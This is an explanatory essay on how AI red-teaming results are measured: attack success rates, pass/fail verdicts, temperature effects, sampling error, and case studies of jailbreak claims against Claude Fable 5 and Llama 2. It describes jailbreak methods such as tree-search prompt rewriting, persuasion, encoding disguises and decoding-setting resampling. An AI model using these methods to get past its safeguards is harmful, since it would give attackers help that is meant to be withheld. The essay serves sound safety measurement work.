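# Pass/Fail Verdicts and Attack Success Rates in AI Red-Teaming

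## What a red-team figure measures

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses and repair them. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before AI developers did. In AI, the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a phishing campaign, and many add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Red-teamers try to get a harmful answer anyway, and a technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

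*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that red-teaming results can be qualitative or quantitative. A single transcript of a model giving help it should have withheld proves that the failure can happen. Increasingly, though, testers publish numbers, and readers use them to decide which of two models is safer or whether a new safeguard works. These numbers need more care, because a language model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Any count of breaches is therefore a sample, and a figure based on it is an estimate of a probability, even when the published result is only that the model passed.

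### From request to verdict

A test starts from a list of requests. A request is one harmful goal put to the model, so ten phrasings of the same phishing question are still one request. In each attempt, the attacker writes a prompt, the model writes a response, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or another language model.

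Chance first affects the figure when the tester picks the requests. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful things people might ask for, and a different hundred requests would have given a different figure. The attacker is another source of chance. Human attackers vary in skill and luck, and many automated attacks are random by design. The program generates altered versions of a prompt, and a second run generates different ones. For this reason, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), which examines four automated attacks, treats an attack's success rate as a random variable.

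A model's responses to the same request can also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, under different random seeds and settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew different verdicts on different runs, a variation that a single run would have missed. The verdicts had three grades (refusal, partial help and compliance), so not every change was from refusal to full compliance. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

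The success rate also depends on the judge. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, and a judge that marks a borderline response as a success half the time. The same ten responses can produce a success rate from 70% to 100%, depending on how the judge marks the three borderline ones.

A judge can also err consistently in one direction, and repetition does not correct this. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it marks as successes. Judge precision is the share of responses marked as successes that are harmful.

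A red-team figure is meant to estimate an exact quantity that the tester wants to know, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers often leave it unstated. To state it, a tester has to say what an ideal judge would count as a success, which population of requests the list represents, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the number of tries. In medicine, they point out, it would be a mistake to rank two drugs by survival rates if one trial measured survival after three years and the other after two, however many patients took part. They find the equivalent mistake in published comparisons of jailbreaks.

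### Temperature, and why zero is not a cure

Most of the model's randomness comes from a deliberate design choice. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, known as a logit. The software converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax and then draws the next token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

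The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token of a response. Suppose it has only two tokens to choose from, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal scores three points higher. At $T=1$ the answer has a 4.7% chance. At $T=0.5$ its chance falls to 0.25%, and at $T=2$ it rises to 18%. At $T=0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a rule called greedy decoding. A full response involves hundreds of such draws, and temperature's effect on the measured success rate has to be found by experiment. In experiments on the Llama 2 models, the effect was less obvious than this example suggests.

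Testers can't rely on greedy decoding to make a real service return the same response to the same prompt every time, even though it involves no random draws. Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0, both on its own servers and on those of cloud providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this unintended randomness from the intended kind and traces it to the other requests a server is processing and to differences between the machines that handle successive requests.

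Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, explains how rounding can make a model's output depend on server traffic. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds the same numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order affects the result: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The logits therefore shift very slightly with the traffic. When two tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

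He sent one harmless prompt 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; at the next token, 992 had one token and 8 had another. After He rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. The repair makes the model slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 in the faster of two repaired versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive, since a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

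Responses can differ in wording and still get the same verdict, as when a model rephrases a refusal. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these figures measure consistency of wording, not safety. Larsen compared verdicts and found that even with greedy decoding, between 5% and 12% of the harmful requests changed verdict across five runs, though some of those changes came from the judge.

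Testers cannot choose the temperature for many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the setting out. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* list 1.0 as the only value developers may enter for those two earlier models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT-5 either.

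Testing at temperature 0 also has risks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning from Evan Miller, who has written on error bars for model evaluations, that lowering the temperature may only move the variance elsewhere or bias the result. Suppose a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. The variance of that chance between questions is 1/12. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1, so the variance triples to 1/4. *GYROval* reports the same two values. Repeating each question averages out the noise in its answers but doesn't reduce the differences between questions. For red-teaming, the bias is the greater worry. A request that succeeds 5% of the time at the setting customers use may never succeed under greedy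 decoding, in which case the tester records a zero for a weakness that customers can find.

### Four forms of report

A pass/fail verdict compares a test's outcome with a preset limit. The limit might be no breaches, or no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across nearly all harmful requests in a domain. The verdict depends on how hard the testers tried, but it is usually reported without that information.

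The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of either requests or attempts that the judge marks as successful, and usage is divided between the two. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes ASR as typically a share of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues find that, despite the name, it reflects the share of the attacker's goals that were met. If a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and gets 50 successes, spread over 20 of the requests, the ASR is 5% of attempts or 20% of requests. Readers can't tell which figure they are looking at unless the denominator is given.

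ASR@n is the share of requests for which at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds. Repeating or varying an attempt up to $n$ times in this way is called best-of-n sampling. Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if all of $k$ repeated verdicts come out harmful, because they consider a prompt that works every time more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. For a request that succeeds half the time, ten tries give a 99.9% success rate under ASR@n and 0.1% under the stricter rule.

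Finally, testers can report effort. Attempts until breach is the number of attempts made up to and including the first success, and some reports give hours or dollars instead. If a test ends without a breach, the result is censored, meaning the tester knows only that a breach takes more effort than was spent, such as more than fifty attempts after fifty failures. Leaving these tests out of an average makes the model look weaker than it is.

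ASR@n and attempts until breach both follow from the per-attempt success probability, the chance $p$ that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row fail is $(1-p)(1-p)$, and the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. At least one success is the only other possibility:

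$$P(\text{at least one success in } n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one breach in ten attempts is 9.6%, almost ten times the chance in one attempt. Each further attempt adds less to the total, and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate a 98% chance of a breach in 392 attempts.

The derivation assumes that the attempts are independent and that $p$ stays the same. Independence is a reasonable assumption when each attempt opens a new conversation and the service keeps no record of earlier ones. An adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt based on earlier refusals, breaks both assumptions and will often do better than the formula predicts. The attacker can also do worse than predicted if the service suspends accounts after several suspicious prompts.

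### Two models, four answers

Two hypothetical models are tested on the same 100 requests. Each attack attempt on Model A has a 1% chance of success, whatever the request. Attacks on Model B always succeed on two of the requests and never on the other 98. Both models are simplified, and real models show some of each pattern.

| Form of report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No breach allowed, one attempt per request | passes 37% of the time | never passes |
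| ASR@1 (average, share of requests) | 1% | 2% |
| ASR@100 (average, share of requests) | 63% | 2% |
| Attempts until breach of a given request | median 69 | 1 for two requests, never for 98 |

The same two models compare differently depending on how many attempts are allowed per request. With one attempt, A looks twice as safe as B. With two, their attack success rates are nearly equal, at 1.99% for A and 2% for B. With three, A's rate is already higher, and with a hundred it reaches 63%, since $1-0.99^{100}=0.63$, while B's is still 2%.

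The pass/fail test favours A, but the result is largely luck. A passes only if all 100 attempts fail, and the probability of that is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. With ten attempts per request instead of one, A would pass about four times in 100,000. Both models are more likely to pass a smaller test. If ten requests are drawn at random from the list and each is attempted once, A passes 90% of the time and B 81%. A developer who reports only that a model passed leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the result.

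Ranking A and B by the number of attempts until breach gives different results depending on what the attacker wants. For A, the chance of a breach first exceeds one half at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at the 299th. B fails on the first attempt if the attacker wants one of its two weak requests, but it never fails on any other request, so a tester who gives up on one of the others after 50 or 5,000 attempts can report only a censored result. If the attacker will accept a breach on any request and goes through the list once in random order, the median for B is 30 attempts, and B now looks weaker than A, whose median is still 69.

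The formula applies to each request with that request's own $p$, and the results can then be averaged over the list. Averaging $p$ first overstates the risk whenever requests differ in $p$, and the error grows the more they differ. In the example, putting B's ASR@1 of 2% into the formula gives an ASR@100 of $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, when the true figure is 2%.

### Sampling error, and what repetition can add

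Even when two testers agree on which quantity to estimate, their figures will differ by chance. In a run of one attempt on each of the 100 requests, A produces one success on average, but exactly two in 18% of runs and more than two in another 8%. So in about a quarter of runs, A will look no better than B on the measure that favours A.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the test, would catch the true value about 95% of the time. The textbook version for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent trials is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 2 successes in 100 it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative success rate is nonsense. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, which stays usable when the rate is close to 0 or 1:

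$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 2 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%. For 1 in 100, it is 0.2% to 5.4%, most of which lies within the first interval. For no successes in 100, the upper end is still 3.7%, so an attack that never succeeds in a test of this size could still have a success probability of a few per cent.

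Running more attempts on the same requests does not necessarily make the estimate more precise, because $n$ in these formulas counts independent trials, and repeated attempts on one request are not independent evidence about requests in general. Suppose the list of 100 is a random draw from a large pool of similar requests, and the tester makes 100 attempts on each. Model B gives 200 successes in 10,000 attempts, all from two requests on which every attempt succeeds. Treating all 10,000 attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. But the 99 repeats of each request add no information about the pool, so the evidence is still two weak requests in a hundred, and the interval is still 0.6% to 7.0%.

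Statisticians call this clustering. With $R$ requests and $m$ attempts on each, the variance of the estimated ASR, taken as a share of attempts, has two parts:

$$\frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ between requests}}{R} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p) \text{ within requests}}{R\,m}$$

More attempts per request shrink only the part on the right. In Model A, every request has the same $p$, so the part on the left is zero and 10,000 attempts are equivalent to 10,000 independent ones. In Model B, the part on the right is zero and they are equivalent to only 100. For anything in between, the effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between requests. If $\rho$ is one half, 100 attempts on each of 100 requests carry about as much information as 198 independent attempts.

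Published intervals differ on this point. Larsen has 17,520 responses from each model but computes the intervals over the 876 requests. For average stability, Larsen redraws the list of requests at random many times to see how far the average moves. Monteuuis and colleagues count each pairing of a prompt with a random seed as a separate trial, so 1,000 prompts and five seeds become 5,000 trials. Their intervals are too narrow to the extent that some prompts are easier to break than others. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of its evaluation set. Its discussion of seeds mentions a set of only ten prompts, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

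The exception is a tester who cares only about these 100 requests, perhaps because a policy names them. In that case, the choice of requests adds no random error, and for Model B even one attempt per request gives the exact ASR.

For a fixed number of attempts, trying new requests estimates ASR@1 more precisely than repeating old ones, because new requests reduce both parts of the variance. Repetition is still useful because it shows what happens when the same request is tried again. Suppose one model complies 2% of the time on every request, while another always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest. A test that draws fresh requests from a large pool and tries each one once will produce the same pattern of data for both models, however long it runs. Only repeated attempts on the same requests can show that the first model's ASR@100 is 87% and the second's is 2%.

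## Pass or fail: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. By the end of the month, the company had reported that the model's safeguards passed their main test, a well-known jailbreaker had announced a way around them, and the US government had forced the model offline over another reported bypass. In an independent study, the strongest attack had a 6.1% success rate. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each party counted something different as a breach.

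Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but adds a layer of safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, which can block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

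### The bounty behind the pass

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find. ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying at launch that an external bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing." The company's system card presents the hours more cautiously, as an estimate. By June 5, participants in the public part of the bounty had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed to represent "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort." These participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, behind similar safeguards that used the same classifier but a probe trained on Opus 4.8's internal activity. Only a smaller, private competition targeted Fable 5 itself, and it drew 2,000 submissions without a successful jailbreak of any kind.

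The public bounty produced two breaches. Each got the model to complete one task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones, with defensive as well as offensive uses. The breaches did not change the headline result because Anthropic had set the limit at a universal jailbreak. It chose that limit because a universal jailbreak allows large-scale harm without a new jailbreak for every task. If the limit had been no breaches, the same 1,000 hours would have ended in a fail.

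The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they met that expectation depends on whether answering a single question counts as a failure or only completing a task does. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers needed was not a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness.

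### Two disputed breaches

Within days of the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method using several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

Anthropic first disputed the evidence. After examining the examples, it told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already publicly available. The models could plausibly have been mixed up, because an answer from Opus 4.8 can appear in a Fable 5 session, although the app notifies the user when this happens.

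Anthropic, which was judging its own product, also disputed the definition of a jailbreak. It held that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. Pliny was counting answers that the model would normally withhold, while Anthropic was counting answers that add to what an attacker could already do. People using these two definitions could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it shows a breach.

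The second dispute had larger consequences. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which could not check nationalities in real time, switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it. To repair the code, the model had to find the flaws, which an attacker could also use.

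Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the report, wrote on her blog that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the researchers had reached behaviour its classifiers were set to block, but called the case borderline because several less capable models could find the same flaws. The case was a breach if the test is whether the safeguards behaved as intended, but not if the test is whether an attacker gained anything new. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30.

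### What one breach proves

Even so, a single breach can be the most useful thing a red team finds. If a developer claims that nobody can make its model give a certain kind of help, one verified transcript refutes the claim. The tester doesn't need to estimate a success rate, so it doesn't matter how they chose the request, how many earlier attempts failed or whether the attempts were independent.

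A breach also gives engineers a specific problem to fix. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The engineers could not have worked out which behaviour to target from an overall success rate.

A yes-or-no question may also be the right one for the gravest harms. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it without repeating the search, so its existence matters more than how many attempts failed before it. A limit fixed in advance leaves a developer less room to argue, after seeing the results, that a slightly higher rate is close enough.

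A breach refutes a claim only if the breach is verified and somebody made that claim. In the system card, Anthropic called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and in its June 12 statement it predicted that testers would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A single success counts against the claim of difficulty only if it took little effort, so readers need the number of attempts or hours to judge it.

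The fix also has to be judged by a rate, because one blocked attempt would not show that the new classifier works. This is presumably why Anthropic reports a percentage. If 1% of attempts still got through, a persistent attacker would probably succeed before long, as with the hypothetical Model A, though Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help the attacker.

### What zero successes can rule out

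A pass can never refute the claim that a jailbreak exists, but it can limit how easy one is to find. The tester takes $(1-p)^n$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail, and looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. After 100 attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about 3%. The Wilson interval gave 3.7% for the same result, mainly because it is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

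The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding the next, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of $\lambda \approx 3/T$. For 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, 10,000 comparable hours after release would yield 30 on average.

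| True rate of discovery | Chance of none in 1,000 hours | Average number in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One per 333 hours | 5% | 30 |
| One per 1,000 hours | 37% | 10 |
| One per 10,000 hours | 90% | 1 |
| None exists | 100% | 0 |

Thirty is an upper limit, not a forecast. The bounty result is just as consistent with a model that has no universal jailbreak, and a reader cannot determine from it alone which row of the table is true. It does make a rate well above the top row implausible. Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 hours without a find to lower the limit to one per 10,000 hours.

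The bound also holds only if the hours after release resemble the hours in the test. Anthropic gives several reasons to doubt this. Bounty participants had no access to the API, the interface through which programs call a model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block. An automated attacker that Anthropic built for its own testing could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. The 1,000 hours were also spent testing Opus 4.8 with a different probe, so applying the bound to Fable 5 assumes that the two sets of safeguards are equally strong.

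It is no safer to assume that the rate stays constant. It can rise because attackers learn from one another and may turn a partial success in the first week into a complete one in the third. It can also fall because the developer repairs weaknesses and closes accounts, and because ordinary users experimenting idly make less progress per hour than people competing for a reward.

The hours within the test may not be independent either. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people each worked 20 hours, and that each person either had or lacked the skill to find a universal jailbreak in that time. The test would then contain 50 independent trials, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6% for the share of such people with the skill, so up to 60 of a thousand new participants could have it. The 100,000 attempts are even less independent, since many would have been small variations on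 an approach that had already failed. Dividing 3 by 100,000 would give a limit of 0.003% per attempt, which is far too low.

Counting the two breaches that Anthropic left out of the headline gives a less reassuring estimate of 20 breaches per 10,000 comparable hours, based on two in 1,000 hours. The exact 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 2 to 72 per 10,000 hours. Even the bounty's own results therefore gave reason to expect more narrow jailbreaks after release.

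By June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This adds less evidence than the date suggests, because the public had used the model for only three days before the suspension.

### A rate instead of a verdict

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attacker model with its refusals removed wrote the prompts for the adaptive attacks. One of these attacks, a tree search, tries several versions of a prompt and develops those that get closest to a harmful answer. Another rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Franco also tried a one-off persuasive rewording and six static disguises, such as encoding the request.

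| Attack | Fable 5: successes / attempts | Opus 4.8: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 477 / 7,826 (6.10%) | 901 / 7,826 (11.51%) |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete) | 162 / 3,766 (4.30%) | 347 / 4,346 (7.98%) |
| One-off persuasion | 42 / 7,826 (0.54%) | 287 / 7,826 (3.67%) |
| Static disguises | 21 / 46,956 (0.04%) | 85 / 46,956 (0.18%) |

Franco reports every success rate as a share of attempts, but counts attempts differently for the static disguises and the tree search. Each of the 7,826 requests counts as six attempts for the static disguises, one per prompt, but as only one for the tree search, which is an entire search. With Franco's settings, a search that starts from a single prompt can send up to 24 prompts, with 3 in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in the third. The tree search's 6.1% success rate on Fable 5 is therefore closer to an ASR@24 than to a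 per-prompt rate, although later prompts build on earlier ones. About half of the successes, 247 of 477, came in the first round.

The choice of denominator could change the headline success rate a lot. Pooling all four attacks gives 702 successes in 66,374 attempts, or 1.1%, because the static disguises supply most of the attempts and almost none of the successes. Even as a share of requests, the static disguises broke at most 0.27% (21 of 7,826), and the tree search's rate was more than twenty times as high. The share of requests broken by at least one of the four attacks is between 6.1% and 9.0%, depending on how often different attacks broke the same request.

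Franco added a second stage of judging to avoid counting harmless responses as successful attacks. A fast scorer marked possible successes during the attack, and three judge models from different companies then re-examined them. A response counted as a success only if at least two judges found it harmful. The second stage can remove false positives but cannot recover harmful responses that the scorer missed, so Franco treats the rates as lower bounds.

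In a later version of the study, Franco reports that the most permissive of the three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the responses it saw, so a response effectively needed a vote from only one of the other two. Under a new panel that required four votes out of five, the tree-search rate fell from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8. For the tree-search and persuasion attacks combined, Fable 5's rate was 4.5% if one vote was enough and 0.8% if all five judges had to agree. Fable 5 remained more robust than Opus 4.8 under every rule, so the ranking of these two models is more dependable than either rate.

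The reason for the ranking is less clear. Fable 5 returned some text to only 56% of the prompts in those two attacks, against 91% for Opus 4.8, and an empty response cannot be harmful. Among the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the two models' rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty response is a successful defence, so it belongs in the denominator when measuring how often an attacker gets harmful text. Empty responses should be excluded when measuring how the model behaves when it replies. Excluding them makes the comparison rougher, though, because the two models did not answer the same prompts.

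Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is fair for an attacker who will accept a harmful answer to any request on a long list. An attacker with one particular goal is less likely to succeed, since the strongest attack on Fable 5 failed on about 94% of the requests.

The study is also consistent with the bounty. Only 3 of the 477 tree-search successes against Fable 5 concerned cybersecurity, about 0.4% of the requests in that category, while Opus 4.8 failed on 83 cybersecurity requests. Nearly two-thirds of Fable 5's failures involved child safety, social harms such as harassment, and bad advice or manipulation. The bounty did not test those areas, so a reader who took its pass as a verdict on the whole model would have been misled.

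### When every model fails

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both fail if no breaches are allowed. A fail under this rule is less informative the larger the test, and almost any model would fail one this large. Even a model that was breached on 0.1% of requests, about a sixtieth of Fable 5's measured rate, would pass only 0.04% of the time.

Anthropic made a related argument against the suspension. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule of recalling models over one such jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but other testers' results support it. Within hours of Fable 5's release, 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, found eleven that worked on the model. It regards eleven as a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short.

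Attack success rates show differences between models that all receive a fail verdict. Anthropic reports that the automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. All three models failed, but Fable 5 would have been far harder to exploit with that tool.

A success rate still counts trivial and disastrous breaches equally. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale that grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. Retries count as effort, so a technique that needs many of them scores lower than one that works on the first or second try.

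With the scale, Pliny, Amazon and Anthropic would have been arguing over the same questions, though they might still have disagreed on the answers. A jailbreak's score also depends on when it is found, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what widely available tools already provide scores 0, however well it works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that did so today would score 0 because every scanner already detects it. Anthropic has also changed what it allows. The later Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in software, so some answers that would have counted as breaches of Fable 5 in June are ordinary use of Fable 5.1.

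## Temperature and repeated sampling: the Llama 2 comparison

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues sent plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and varied only the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token. They reported success on 89% of requests with the 13-billion-parameter chat version. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses far more computation to search for a string of text to add to the request, succeeded on 31%.

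### 392 responses against one

Huang and colleagues tried 49 decoding settings. Some varied the temperature, up to 1.0. Others used top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. The researchers collected eight responses at each setting, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the response that looked most harmful, and a classifier judged it.

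Chouldechova and colleagues point out that GCG refined its added text over 500 steps, but the comparison used only one response per request, generated with the final text at a single setting. The 31% is therefore an ASR@1. The 89% is close to an ASR@392, but not exactly one, because the scoring model could miss a success. When Chouldechova and colleagues instead ran the classifier on every response, the rate rose only modestly.

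With 392 tries per request, a very weak attack can reach an 89% success rate. If each try had the same chance of success on every request, a 0.56% chance would be enough. With only one try per request, that attack would succeed on about one request in 180. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using the intermediate versions of the text it produces.

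### Separating temperature from repetition

The 89% could come from the unusual settings, the number of tries, or both. To find out, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but collected 49 responses for each request at each setting, or 240,100 responses per model. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. They could then calculate both ASR@1 and ASR@49 for each setting.

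On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature, $k$ and $p$. So the settings that Huang and colleagues had described as making the model more vulnerable mostly did not do so for an attacker with one try. Per response, the attack may even be weaker than GCG, at 20% against 31%, although the two figures come from separate experiments. On the smaller chat model, with 7 billion parameters, ASR@1 did rise with temperature.

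An average success rate can stay flat while the success probabilities of individual requests move in opposite directions. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated these probabilities and found that, as the temperature rose, many fell while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it. Both movements are unsurprising given the softmax formula, because a higher temperature pulls the probabilities of competing tokens closer together. In the earlier two-token example, where the refusal led, a higher temperature made an answer more likely. If the answer leads by three points instead, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers its probability from 99.75% to 82%.

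Repetition then magnifies the gains and hides the losses. Here is an invented example with 100 requests:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, 20 weak requests | 100% | 88% |
| Success probability, 60 middling requests | 0% | 4% |
| Success probability, 20 strong requests | 0% | 0% |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 72% |

Making the weak requests slightly harder makes almost no difference to an attacker with 49 tries, since an attempt that works 88% of the time will almost certainly work at least once. The middling requests matter much more, because a 4% chance per attempt becomes $1-0.96^{49}$, or 86%, over 49 attempts. Someone who measures only ASR@1 may conclude that temperature has no effect on safety.

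### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues use cases like this one to derive two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate must be a good measurement of its estimand.

In their drug-trial analogy, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. This is indisputable as a description of those patients. The researchers need a statistical inference to claim that the new drug would also help other patients. They must also show that survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost, before they can call it the better drug. Comparing an ASR@392 with an ASR@1 fails the first condition, just as comparing two-year with three-year survival would. The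 direction of the error is predictable because extra tries can only raise a success rate.

An attack success rate is also specific to the temperature at which it was measured. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists three well-known attacks whose inventors tested them at different temperatures (0, 0.7 and 1.0). The attack normally tested at 1.0 had a success rate against an unmodified model of 20% at that temperature and 2% at 0. Another attack showed no clear trend, so readers can't use a standard conversion to correct for temperature.

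### What resampling achieves on its own

If repetition accounts for so much of an attack's success, a tester should ask how much a jailbreak adds. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2024 evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Chu's team tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but tried the baseline, the request with no jailbreak, only once.

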